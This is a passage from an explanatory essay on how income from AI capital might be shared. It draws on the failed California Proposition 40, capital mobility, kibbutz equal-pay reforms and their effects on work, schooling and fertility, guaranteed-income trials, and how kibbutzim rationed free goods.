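A national tax would be harder to avoid, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed Proposition 40 because he thought a wealth tax in one state would put that state at a disadvantage, but he supports a national minimum tax.

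Voters rejected California's Proposition 40, which had 44.4% support with about 60% of the votes counted (Backus 2026, *California Prop 40 results*). Its opponents raised roughly ten times as much money as its supporters. One committee collected more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin.

Billionaires also spent $159 million on Proposition 42 to protect themselves against future taxes. It bars new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets, which would cover shares in an AI company and probably its trained models. The measure was ahead with 54% when nearly 60% of the votes were in (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

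The money may not have decided the result. Only about half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported Proposition 40, although none of them would have had to pay the tax. The possibility of billionaires leaving was itself an argument against the tax, because California's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Opponents included traditional Democratic allies such as Planned Parenthood, which feared the effect of a mass departure. Owners can therefore gain from the threat of leaving even if most of them never go.

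The healthcare union that sponsored the measure says it may try again in 2028, but Proposition 42 would be an obstacle. A backdated rule would also be less effective the second time, because billionaires would have had about two years' notice.

### Which AI assets can move

A government can also tax capital where it operates, whoever owns it. Trammell and Patel argue that this will become harder, because people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. They think the mobility of capital is probably the main reason governments already tax income from it at lower rates than wages.

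Most equipment stays where its owner installed it, but it wears out, and the owner can put the replacement somewhere else. Suppose an owner has machines worth 100 in a country that has just raised its taxes. Each year the machines earn 15% of their value, and 10% of them wear out. The owner invests all the earnings in similar machines abroad. Ignoring any tax paid in the meantime, after ten years the owner has machines worth about 35 in the first country and 128 abroad. The share of their total value that the owner could keep by leaving has risen from zero to almost 80%, without any machine being moved.

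Faster growth would let investors shift their capital between countries sooner. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to one of them. At a return of 5% a year, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take no more than a year.

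With full automation, factories would also no longer need local workers. American firms are already building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there, not the workforce. Trammell and Patel add that new technology might eventually let owners put large amounts of capital in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Some of the assets an AI company depends on can move more easily than others. The middle column of the table is partly inference, and most of the measures in the last column come from the survey by Growiec and colleagues.

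| Asset | Could its owner move it? | How a government might still collect |
|---|---|---|
| Land | No | Land tax |
| Power supply | Hardly, once built | Tax on electricity, which meters already record |
| Data centres and robots | Chips and robots can be shipped, and new ones can go elsewhere | Permits that firms must buy before building |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) | Yes, as a computer file | Tax on the use of AI models |
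| Company's legal home | Yes, largely on paper | Charges based on sales inside the country |

The assets that cannot move earn the least. Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources receive at most about 5% of world income. A tax cannot take more than a resource earns without making it worthless to own. If governments took all of this income and divided it equally, each person would receive at most about 5% of the average income. Natural resources' share of world income would probably rise if robot factories and solar panels began to fill the world, but Trammell and Patel think that is a long way off.

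Model weights are the easiest asset to move, but they may not matter most. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to be the bottleneck, so they think AI software's share of income will eventually shrink, and revenue from a tax on the use of AI models will shrink with it. The weights are also of little use without chips and electricity. A country that could keep its data centres could tax most of the income from AI even if the weights were moved elsewhere.

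The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that countries jointly cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a citizen's dividend. Growiec and colleagues think permit fees would be relatively hard to evade, because firms pay before they build anything. But a country that sold expensive permits while its neighbours required none would probably get few data centres.

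A company could not avoid a charge on domestic sales by moving its head office abroad, because it would have to pay the charge to keep selling in the country. Such charges give a government less power over companies as its citizens get poorer. If people lived mainly on payments from the state, companies would be paying only for access to money that the state had already collected.

Agreement between countries would help with almost every asset in the table, since owners would have fewer places to go. Large countries can now punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves, because the haven's small population limits its economy. Trammell and Patel warn that with full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others combined and become strong enough to threaten them. They see a "tenuous hope" that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor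 and enforce.

Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as production needed them. If savers insist on a 5% return and a tax takes half of what their capital earns, only investments that yield at least 10% before tax go ahead. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The easier it is to move capital or replace people with machines, the more investment a given tax drives away. A country could therefore lose by taxing AI capital heavily too early, although waiting would give owners more time to prepare.

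### People with nothing to withdraw

When an engineer left a kibbutz, the income it shared among its members shrank. It also shrank when a cook left, though by less. If human work earned nothing, everyone else would have more when someone without capital left. In the example of one owner and 99 other people, the owner would give up 99 of every 100 units of income under equal sharing. The others could not strike or withhold taxes, because they would have no jobs and no income of their own.

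People could also be legally free to leave an AI-run allocation but have no other place that would support them. Suppose a country of 10 people earns 100 from its capital and pays each person 10. If it admits an eleventh person who brings no capital, each payment falls to 9.1. Today the newcomer could make up the difference by working. Kibbutzim screened applicants for a similar reason, and rich countries in an automated world would have a stronger one. More people might also want to move if poor countries stop catching up with rich ones. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen because poor countries have grown by giving underused workers better equipment.

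*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. States have depended on their citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without constant coercion. The paper argues that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced people in all these roles, the pressure on governments to serve people would weaken, even if nobody repealed a law or cancelled an election.

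Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Such governments don't need their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. An AI-run state might still hold votes, but they would matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and so become wealthier.

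Stiefenhofer (2025) makes a related point in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, drawing on the philosopher David Gauthier, who based morality on cooperation that benefits everyone involved. If AI systems could produce everything without human help, owners would no longer gain from cooperating with workers. On a theory like Gauthier's, owners would then have little reason to accept rules that favoured workers.

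Evidence from rentier states does not prove that citizens lose influence when their government has income from sources other than taxes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that political rights can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, so we cannot infer from its experience what would happen if that dependence ended.

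Retired kibbutz members are a small-scale example of people whose work was no longer needed. The pay reforms did not leave them without support. They could vote on the reforms, and state rules guaranteed them a pension. But working members also had personal reasons to support them, since many were the retirees' children and all expected to grow old themselves. Someone who owned a large share of the world's AI capital would have little reason to expect ever to live on the common payment.

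### Votes, law and early ownership

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for including only developments that make matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do to them, as depositors withdraw their money from a bank they believe is about to fail. They could form movements and demand new laws well before machines took over their jobs.

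Strikes work only while employers need workers, so people who organised early would have more bargaining power than people who waited until their wages collapsed. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that a smooth decline is inevitable, but resistance could still fail. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI surveillance might let a government predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

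Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after most labour has lost its economic value. They argue that as long as it does, redistribution should become easier because it would no longer discourage work. They also suggest that political power can come from the ability to cause damage as well as from being needed in production, as when a worker demands $100,000 a year for not releasing a virus. They hope for a milder form of power that gives people a say without letting them cause a global catastrophe. It is hard to think of one that a government would let everyone have. A strike is easier to tolerate because strikers only withhold their own work.

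*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the fear that companies run by AI systems would come to control much of the economy. It argues that governments could tax these companies' assets and redistribute the money, and that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This shows that sharing would be legally possible, but voters might not choose it. Californians had the legal power to tax billionaires, but they declined to use it and apparently made such taxes harder to pass in future. Legal protections can entrench owners' position as well as everyone else's.

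Spreading ownership early would avoid much of the problem. If everyone owns the average amount of capital, k equals m, and the condition for staying becomes f ≤ 1. Nobody gains by leaving, even if they can take everything with them, so a government would not need to stop people from leaving or recover assets from abroad.

Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood see universal basic capital partly as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. The founders of the kibbutzim agreed to share under similar uncertainty. Large shareholders in AI companies already have a good idea of whether they would gain or lose from sharing, so this reason to agree is weakening. Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan by Garman that would require large firms to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Basing each firm's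 contribution on its domestic sales would reduce the gain from moving abroad. But the transfer would have to pass while today's owners could still leave or campaign against it.

Equal ownership would not last by itself. Trammell and Patel expect people who save more, or who have access to better investments, to grow steadily richer than others once wages no longer matter. Suppose two people start with the same capital and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half of the income. After 50 years, the saver has about ten times as much as the spender, or 1.8 times the average of the two. If they then began to share equally, the saver would stay only if leaving meant losing at least 45% of the saver's capital.

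Growiec and colleagues consider a ban on selling or accumulating the equal stakes essential. The ban would keep those stakes equal but would not stop other private capital from becoming more unequal. Trammell and Patel would therefore tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they spend themselves, so such a tax would probably reduce saving by less than a tax on the capital of the living.

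## Effort and schooling under equal pay

Equal sharing can make a community poorer even if nobody leaves, because members gain almost nothing from working harder or learning more. In a kibbutz where 400 members share all earnings equally, a member whose extra work brings in 1,000 shekels receives 2.50 of them. If the kibbutz took only 20% of earnings and shared that equally, the same member would keep 800 shekels and get back 0.50.

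Suppose the extra work takes effort worth 300 shekels to the member. The community as a whole gains 700 if the member does it, but under equal sharing the member loses 297.50. If all 400 members refuse for this reason, each ends up 700 worse off than if all had done the work. With the 20% tax, each would do it for their own benefit.

Group size makes little difference to this calculation once there are more than a few dozen members. The worker's share of the 1,000 shekels is 10 in a group of 100 and 1 in a group of 1,000, and both are small rewards. Size has more effect on how well members can see what the others are doing.

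### Why members worked anyway

Most traditional kibbutz jobs were easy to watch. Orange pickers could count the bags that the person next to them had filled, and milking and kitchen work were just as visible. Members lived next door to their co-workers and ate with them in the dining hall, so gossip about a shirker spread quickly. A veteran of Degania remembered a man who had not done his share of the work. Nobody said a word to him, but he left the next morning because of the atmosphere around him at dinner. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 78*, Abramitzky also says that other members would not sit with a shirker at meals.

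Hard workers gained esteem. Kibbutzim rotated the posts of secretary, treasurer and farm manager among the members others thought contributed most. These posts brought prestige but no extra pay.

Kibbutzim also had formal rules. A work organiser assigned jobs and could give a lazy member the unpleasant ones. Ma'agan Michael, a wealthy kibbutz of about 2,000 residents, still pays families an income that varies only with their age and structure. Mulligan (2023), in *Economics Lessons from the Kibbutzim*, reports from a visit that the kibbutz requires 45 hours of work a week from most adults and 37.5 from mothers, and that it can expel a member for poor performance. Kibbutzim have rarely expelled anyone. Expelling a shirker would usually mean expelling a family, and fear of expulsion would have made the kibbutz less valuable to members as insurance.

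Abramitzky says in the interview that his grandmother, who helped found a kibbutz, did not miss a day's work in 55 years. He expects such idealism to weaken among the founders' children, who grew up on a kibbutz without choosing it. Kibbutzim tried to pass on their values through collective education, including communal children's houses. *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence* (Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues, 2019) found that children raised in these houses resembled their parents less than kibbutz children raised at home did, and that the houses helped children with below-average parents. But the study is about human capital, so it cannot show whether the houses made anyone more willing to work for the group.

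### How much members shirked

These accounts show that kibbutzim put pressure on shirkers, but not how much work the pressure produced. The best measurements are of working hours. In the censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995, kibbutz members aged 25 to 64 worked longer weeks than Jewish Israelis in cities or in other rural places. Every kibbutz still had equal sharing in those years, so this is good evidence that equal pay did not make people stay at home. The census figures may overstate the difference, because cooking, laundry and childcare counted as jobs in a kibbutz, while families elsewhere did much of this work unpaid.

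The evidence on how carefully members worked is weaker than the evidence on their hours. In a 2005 survey, members rated the work ethic in their own kibbutz from 1 to 4. Ratings were lower where pay was more equal, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth, although they did not fall steadily with each step towards equality. Members of the more equal kibbutzim rated the social atmosphere and cultural life higher, so their lower ratings of work ethic did not just reflect a negative view of kibbutz life in general. The surveys of members from 1993 to 2011, described earlier, also pointed to a better work ethic after the reform. However, some earlier case studies had found kibbutz members more motivated than other Israelis.

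Neighbours may have been able to enforce hours better than quality of work, which would reconcile these findings. They would easily notice when someone did not turn up at the factory, but would find it much harder to tell whether a person who was there all day was trying to improve how it ran.

The evidence lacks a comparison of what the same people produced per hour in the same jobs before and after the pay reform. Kibbutz living standards were above the Israeli average for many years, which shows that equal pay was compatible with prosperity. But state support and cheap loans also contributed, so living standards are a poor measure of effort.

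### Exam results after the pay reform

Schooling is easier to measure than effort at work, because national exams apply the same standard to everyone. Using data from two kibbutzim, Abramitzky and Lavy found that each year of education raised pay by about 8% after the reform, the same return as in Israel as a whole. They asked whether high-school students then worked harder.

The answer comes from comparing 74 kibbutzim that reformed in 1998–2000 with 33 that reformed in 2003–04. Abramitzky and Lavy took students who started tenth grade in 1995 or 1996, before any of these reforms could affect them, and students who started in 1999 or 2000, when only the first group of kibbutzim had reformed. There were 3,349 students in all. The estimated effect is

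(change in results in early-reforming kibbutzim) − (change in late-reforming kibbutzim).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as easier exams. The two researchers also adjusted for each student's family background and for lasting differences between kibbutzim.

The main outcome was the matriculation certificate, or *bagrut*, which students need for most higher education. The table shows effects on the exam score in points and other effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

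| Outcome | Early reformers before reform | Effect of the reform | Effect after adjusting for other kibbutz reforms | Effect of three years of full reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 95.1% | +3.3 (1.7) | +4.8 (2.0) | +2.9 (2.2) |
| Average exam score | 70.6 | +3.5 (1.6) | +4.5 (2.0) | +4.3 (2.1) |
| Matriculation certificate | 54.9% | +4.9 (3.5) | +7.6 (4.2) | +8.2 (4.9) |
| Certificate that met university requirements | 51.6% | +6.0 (3.6) | +8.2 (4.3) | +10.0 (4.9) |

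The rise in exam scores equals 0.17 standard deviations, a moderate gain. The effect on certificates is less certain because its standard error is large. Students who spent all three years of high school under full differential pay improved more than those in kibbutzim with the combined model. Three years of the combined model raised scores by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. If pay caused the improvement, we would expect larger changes in pay to produce larger gains. The results fit that pattern, but the differences between these groups are imprecisely estimated.

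Most of the improvement came from students whose mothers had 12 years of schooling or less. Their scores rose by 6.2 points and their chance of a certificate by 11.6 percentage points. The results of students with more educated mothers hardly changed. Abramitzky and Lavy suggest that these students may have studied hard already, while the others needed an outside incentive. Students with less educated parents had also just seen their parents' income fall, which may have frightened them into studying. The gap between the two groups is statistically significant for certificates in the basic comparison (p = 0.04), but not after adjusting for other kibbutz reforms. Boys also seemed to respond more than girls, with gains of 4.8 points against 2.6, but this difference could be due to chance.

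### Could something else explain the results?

Kibbutzim chose when to reform, so the early and late groups might have differed in other ways. But before the reform, their students had similar backgrounds and results, and results in both groups had been improving at the same rate since 1993. Abramitzky and Lavy also repeated the comparison with students who started tenth grade in 1995–96 and 1997–98, as if the reform had come between them. The estimated effect of this false reform was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Kibbutzim that never reformed would have been a worse comparison, because their crisis had been milder and they had then set out to revive communal values.

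Better schools are unlikely to explain the effect, because kibbutz teenagers usually attended schools outside the kibbutz, together with children from other kibbutzim and villages. Students in the late-reforming kibbutzim may have started studying harder too because they expected their own kibbutz to reform, which would make the estimated effect too small.

Many kibbutzim had also begun to charge for meals, electricity and laundry, and to introduce private health insurance. This could have taught teenagers that they would have to look after themselves. As the table shows, the estimates grow slightly when Abramitzky and Lavy adjust for these changes, which suggests that the pay reform had an effect of its own. But a vote to end equal pay was also a strong message about self-reliance, and no adjustment can separate the effect of that message from the effect of the pay itself.

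The 8% return probably overstates how much the incentive changed, because even under equal sharing, education brought prestige and was valuable to anyone who might leave. Kibbutz students also did fairly well under equal pay. About 55% of those in the 1995 and 1996 groups earned the certificate, compared with 52% of all Israeli high-school seniors a few years later.

The benefits were less clear after high school. By the 2010–11 school year, when the former students were about 30, the reform had raised enrolment in academic colleges by 7 percentage points. Enrolment in universities, which are harder to get into, fell by 3 points, although that estimate could be due to chance. Total years of education after high school rose by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.17. The reform may therefore have changed what people studied more than how long they studied.

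### University degrees

The main result of a 2024 study by Abramitzky and colleagues concerns which subjects people chose to study. It covers people who were already in their twenties when their kibbutz changed its pay system. The researchers compared 32 kibbutzim that reformed pay in 1998–99 with 29 that did so in 2004–05, and followed members aged 22 to 27 for four years.

The reform raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by 3.3 percentage points (standard error 1.6), an increase of about 40% over the 8.2% in kibbutzim that had not yet reformed. All of the increase came from the sciences, where the share with a degree rose by 3.8 points from 2.2%. The share with humanities degrees did not change. Every subject had paid the same under equal sharing, and members now moved into those that paid best. Their predicted earnings rose by about 309 shekels a month, or roughly 4%, based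 on average pay by subject rather than what they later earned.

Men and women responded about equally overall. The men's rate nearly doubled from a very low base of 3.9%. Women's science degrees rose by 5.5 percentage points, while their social science degrees fell by 2 points.

The reform mainly affected members who were already able to take a degree. It raised the share with a degree by 18.2 percentage points among those who had taken advanced maths at school, and by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points among the others. Abramitzky and colleagues think the effect was large because equal sharing had left many able people without a science degree. The response to higher graduate pay has been much weaker in the United States, where most able people were already studying science.

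A placebo test that assumed a reform between 1989–90 and 1995–96 showed no effect on degrees, and using young adults in Tel Aviv for comparison gave similar results. Because the follow-up covers four years, some of the increase may come from members who would have earned degrees anyway but finished them sooner. In that case, the long-run increase would be smaller than 40%. The gap between early and late reformers had closed by 2007, but the late group had also reformed by then, so the closing of the gap doesn't show whether the early group's gain was only a matter of timing.

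### The number of children

Parents under equal sharing paid almost none of the cost of another child. The kibbutz provided food, clothes, childcare and a larger home, and time away from work did not reduce the family's budget. In a kibbutz of 200 families, each family paid one two-hundredth of the cost of its own children. Kibbutz women had, on average, about 0.45 more children than women in Israeli cities.

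Between 1996 and 2005, 166 of 259 kibbutzim shifted the costs of raising children to individual families. *Changing the Cost of Children and Fertility* (Ebenstein, Hazan and Simhon, 2014) followed women who were 25 to 40 in 1995 and estimated that the change reduced lifetime births by 0.59 per woman. The published version puts the fall at 0.65. Another version of the research, *Raising the Financial Costs of Children and Fertility Responses*, found a decline of only 6–15%, or about 0.2 to 0.45 of a child for a woman who would otherwise have had three, and concluded that money might be a fairly modest influence.

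The researchers got the larger estimate by using each kibbutz's wealth to predict whether it would shift costs to parents, which poorer kibbutzim were more likely to do, and then comparing births. This method works only if wealth did not affect births in any other way. But a couple in an indebted kibbutz might also have had fewer children because their income had fallen or the future looked uncertain. The researchers reply that wealth and births were unrelated before the crisis. That is weak reassurance, because at that time the guarantees between kibbutzim let a poor one spend almost as much as a rich one.

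The link between wealth and births was strongest in large kibbutzim, and Ebenstein and colleagues suggest that social pressure had limited family size in small ones. This would be an exception to Abramitzky's finding that size made no difference to whether a kibbutz kept equal sharing. Neighbours may have found it easier to comment on someone's work than on how many children they had, except where everyone knew each other very well.

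### If AI does the productive work

None of these studies deals with AI, so applying them to an AI-run economy requires some assumptions. Idleness would clearly reduce output less in such an economy. If human work accounts for two-thirds of output and everybody works 10% less, output falls by about 7%. If human work accounts for only 3%, output falls by 0.3%. The standard objection to equal sharing would then be much weaker.

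People would still have to learn, care for one another, take part in politics and check the AI systems' work. The free-rider problem applies to all of these if the reward doesn't depend on doing them well. For example, if an inspector finds an error in an AI system that divides goods among a million people, and correcting it saves a million dollars, the inspector's equal share of the savings is one dollar.

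Kibbutz methods would be of limited help with such work. Members could see who milked the cows, but an inspector who approves every AI decision without reading it can spend as long at a desk as one who checks each decision. If kibbutz pressure did enforce hours better than quality, it was weakest at enforcing what matters most in oversight, the quality of the work. One remedy would be to plant known errors and reward the inspectors who catch them. Neighbours could still notice whether someone visited a sick parent or helped to run a school, but in a large city they would notice much less than kibbutz members did.

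Learning could suffer even without a rule of equal pay. If AI pushed skilled people's wages down to everyone else's level, education would bring almost no financial return, as in a collective kibbutz. The degree study suggests that fewer people would then choose computing and engineering, which would help them understand the AI systems they were supposed to supervise. The exam study suggests that children of less educated parents would lose the most motivation. Knowledge of how the systems worked could become concentrated in families that valued learning for its own sake.

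Both studies measured what happened when the financial return to education rose, and a fall might not have the opposite effect. Kibbutz students also knew that education would pay if they left, an incentive that would disappear if skills earned little anywhere. Still, more than half of kibbutz students passed their exams when equal pay gave them no financial reason to. AI tutors could also make learning easier. A community that wanted expert overseers could pay them more, although that would depart from equal shares.

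The kibbutz evidence suggests that an equal payment for every person, including children, would also lead some couples to have larger families, because it would cover part of the cost of raising a child. The supply of cheap goods could probably keep up with a larger population, but each person's share of land would shrink. Parents would still have to give up time, so the increase in births could be small.

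### What the cash trials measured

Researchers have directly tested how people behave when they receive money without working for it. In the largest of the detailed American trials, run by the research organisation OpenResearch, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40%.

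Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, figures updated 2025) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. The share of recipients in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was $1,800 a year lower, and their partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For each dollar a household received, it earned 29 cents less. Most recipients kept working, and incomes rose in both groups over the three years, though by less among recipients.

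Recipients spent the largest part of the time saved on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small changes in the time people spent on childcare, job searching or self-improvement. They found no increase in degrees overall, although younger recipients may have studied more. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that people under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to be employed, with no significant effect on those over 30. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found that parents reported spending more money on their children and supervising them more closely. They seem to have done this without spending more hours on childcare.

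These results give little support to the hope that people freed from work will turn to study, care or public life on their own. But an extra hour or two a week is not much time to reorganise a life around, and people with no job at all might use their free time differently.

Other trials appear to contradict this. *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) combined the results of several American trials and found them consistent with no appreciable reduction in work. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) examined 30 randomised trials with employment results. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight because the results of small trials vary more by chance, and many of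 the small trials lost track of a substantial share of their participants. Payments of this size therefore most likely reduce work modestly.

### Why a trial is not a rehearsal

A trial of this kind lasts a few years and pays a few people. Someone who gave up a job for good would be in trouble when the money stopped. At a discount rate of 4%, $12,000 a year for three years is worth about $33,000 today, while $12,000 a year forever is worth $300,000. If people plan ahead, the permanent payment should reduce work much more. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial seem to have planned ahead less than this calculation assumes, since they used nearly all the money as it arrived, on spending or shorter hours. The difference in how much the two payments reduce work may therefore be smaller than the sums suggest, but we can't measure it with a three-year trial.

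When a trial gives money to only a thousand people in two states, their friends and neighbours go on working. Recipients who stop working have few people to spend their free time with, and they may still feel embarrassed to be without a job. These pressures could weaken if everyone received the payment. Kibbutz members worked under equal pay partly because everyone around them did, and a trial cannot show whether such a norm would survive if a whole country no longer needed wages.

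A universal payment would also change prices and wages. If millions of people worked less, employers might have to pay more to attract staff, and if tenants everywhere had more to spend, landlords could raise rents. Recipients in the OpenResearch study faced no new tax because donors and a research grant helped to pay for it. A government that funded a universal payment by taxing wages would discourage work further.

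Recipients also kept what they earned on top of the grant, apart from ordinary taxes and any loss of benefits. Under equal sharing they would have kept almost nothing. A cash trial therefore measures what people do when they need money less, but not what they do when extra work brings them almost no money. All the trials also took place in an economy where people who wanted to work could look for a job, which might not be true if AI did most of the work.

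Kibbutzim resemble a permanent universal arrangement more closely than cash trials do, because everyone lived under equal pay and children grew up expecting it. The exam and degree studies are therefore a better guide to how a lifelong guarantee would affect schooling. In a cash trial, a teenager whose parents receive $1,000 a month for three years still has to prepare for a career.

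## Free goods and the judging of needs

Cash trials give people money to spend as they like. For much of their history, kibbutzim instead gave their members goods, so they also had to decide who received which ones. They could not decide this just by keeping incomes equal, because two members on the same budget might want different things, and one of them might be ill.

### From free goods to a personal budget

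Kibbutzim distributed goods in several ways at once. According to Abramitzky, they provided meals, medical care, schooling and retirement benefits directly and free of charge. At first they also allocated other goods, especially durable ones, to members item by item. By the end of the 1920s they had sorted these goods into categories such as clothing, and members could choose among the goods in each category.

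The sociologist Palgi writes in *Kibbutz* that kibbutzim began to replace direct supply with money in the late 1980s. Members received a sum for meals or electricity and could buy inside or outside the kibbutz. Many kibbutzim eventually merged these sums into a general personal budget.

Suppose a kibbutz spends 100 shekels a month per member on clothes and 100 on travel. If it issues the clothes itself, members wear what they are given. With a budget for each category, they can choose their own clothes, but someone who never travels can't spend the travel money on clothes. A general budget of 200 shekels lets members divide the money between the two as they like.

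| Method | What members choose | What the kibbutz has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Free supply | How much to take | What to provide, and how much of it |
| Issue of items | Very little | Who needs which item |
| Budget by category | Items within the category | How much to allow for each category |
| General personal budget | Almost everything the budget covers | The size of the budget, and who needs more |

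With each step down the table, the kibbutz has to know less about its members' tastes. It still has to know about their needs, since a member who must spend 80 of 200 shekels on medicine has less left for everything else. Many kibbutzim settled on a compromise, which the Jewish Virtual Library describes as a fixed contribution towards bills for food, energy, clothing, transport and some non-essential medical costs, with members paying anything above it.

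Kibbutzim also moved away from sharing everything so that members would take better care of property. Students' notes in the University of Wisconsin's *The Kibbutz* (2003), which summarise older accounts, report that members looked after communal clothes and cars badly, so kibbutzim let them have some things of their own.

### Special requests

No standard allotment could cover a university course, a long trip or an unusual medical treatment. When a member asked to study, a committee elected by the members had to weigh that person's wishes against the cost and the benefit to everyone else. Kibbutzim that paid for agronomy but not law were judging the community's needs as much as the student's.

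*The kibbutz under pressure* (Tramer, 1992) describes a kibbutz in the Jordan Valley where members had to apply to the secretary for a holiday. According to a member called Amnon, some people took numerous days off without asking and suffered no penalty. He wanted the kibbutz to require a set number of hours and let people take the rest of their time as they pleased.

Illness was harder to judge. *'The children had everything'* (Szego, 2018) quotes Nava, a member of Kibbutz Mashabei Sade, complaining about people who always had an excuse not to work: "one day it's their head, next day it's their back". Some of them may really have been in pain. A kibbutz could demand proof to discourage false claims, but that would humiliate members who were ill.

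Members could also agree on all the facts and still disagree about what someone should have. In the 1950s a boy at Mashabei Sade received a bicycle from friends outside the kibbutz, and no other child there had one. Many members thought the children should share it. The boy's family refused and threatened to leave, and after late-night emergency meetings the others let him keep it. The threat probably influenced the decision more than any principle did. A family with nowhere else to go would have had less bargaining power, even if its child had wanted the bicycle just as much.

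Committee members judged people they worked and ate with, so applicants who were refused could easily suspect favouritism. The suspicion was reasonable in a small community, but anecdotes cannot show how often it was right. Members also found it harder to agree on general principles. The Wisconsin notes quote an article on the kibbutz crisis which found that kibbutzim increasingly struggled to divide budgets in ways all sections of the population accepted.

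### Free food and watchful neighbours

The best account of how free goods worked in practice is the anthropologist Avieli's *The collective and the individual in contemporary kibbutz dining rooms* (2012). He lived for two years in a kibbutz he calls Dagan, and a research assistant observed two others, Mishmar and Tipa.

In the early decades, members had to fill one table before starting the next, usually with eight people to a table, and servers brought the food only when the table was full. Each table received a limited amount. If someone took too much, the others said so, often as a joke that "wasn't really joking", according to Danni, who used to manage Dagan's dining room. Little food was left over, but members had to wait for their table to fill, and when kibbutzim were poor, slow eaters went hungry. A woman from Mishmar remembered coming to lunch hungry and watching the others eat most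 of the food.

Kibbutzim later introduced self-service, which let members choose what to eat and whom to sit with. Danni said that people then loaded their plates and threw good food away. Dog owners put out boxes labelled with their dogs' names to collect the leftovers, which included a lot of meat. Food was free under both systems, so its price cannot explain the change. Members began to waste more when the diners at each table stopped sharing a fixed amount of food from the same dishes.

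They also took food home. Nava told Szego that she had copied her neighbours and taken some schnitzel home after lunch almost every day, until she found ten packets of it in her freezer. Ilan Goldzweig of Kibbutz Gesher Haziv recalled in Hadassah Magazine that he used to take "tons of chicken, too much food" for his family on Friday nights. At Tipa, which still provided free meals, the catering manager locked the refrigerators because members were carrying off boxloads of food and drink.

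The alternative to locks was to watch people. One evening in 2009, a woman at Tipa stopped a man who was taking dinner home and asked whether his wife was all right. He said things were busy with the children. After he left, she remarked that it was his third time that week. Avieli's interviewees repeatedly mentioned surveillance and oppression when they recalled the dining room. They also complained about monotonous, greasy food. Cooks who make one menu for hundreds of people have to decide what they all like, and members who were given meals instead of money could not spend that money elsewhere.

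### Charging for meals and electricity

Tramer's kibbutz had tried to save electricity by appealing to members' consciences. It then gave each household enough money to cover the average electricity use for a household of its size. Households that used less kept the difference, and those that used more paid for the excess. The kibbutz's electricity use fell by 30% in a year.

Suppose a family of four uses an average of 500 units of electricity a month, at one shekel each. Each family of that size receives 500 shekels. A family that uses 400 units keeps 100 shekels, and one that uses 600 must pay another 100 itself. If nobody changes their habits, the kibbutz as a whole spends the same as before. But a family that saves a unit by turning off a heater now keeps the whole shekel, whereas before its share of the saving was a few hundredths of a shekel or less. The kibbutz can therefore discourage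 waste without cutting the average family's standard of living.

Amnon and his wife, Margaret, said they felt freer to use electricity than before, because they would pay for any extra themselves. They still used less than their allowance. They concluded that other people's selfishness had far outweighed their earlier restraint, and Amnon was angry about it.

The 30% figure comes from members of one kibbutz, and Tramer does not compare it with use elsewhere in the same year. A mild winter or worry about debt could explain part of the fall. Still, a large effect is plausible, because people in ordinary apartment buildings also use much less hot water once each household pays for its own.

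The evidence on food is weaker. Avieli cites a kibbutz movement official who said that garbage fell by 75% in dining rooms that charged for meals. The figure is second-hand, and it overstates the saving if members ate at home instead and threw their leftovers away there. At Kibbutz Yaqum, the food services manager told JTA that members wasted less of what had once been free, but the kibbutz had also changed its pay system. The rest of the evidence is anecdotal, including the story of Nava's schnitzel.

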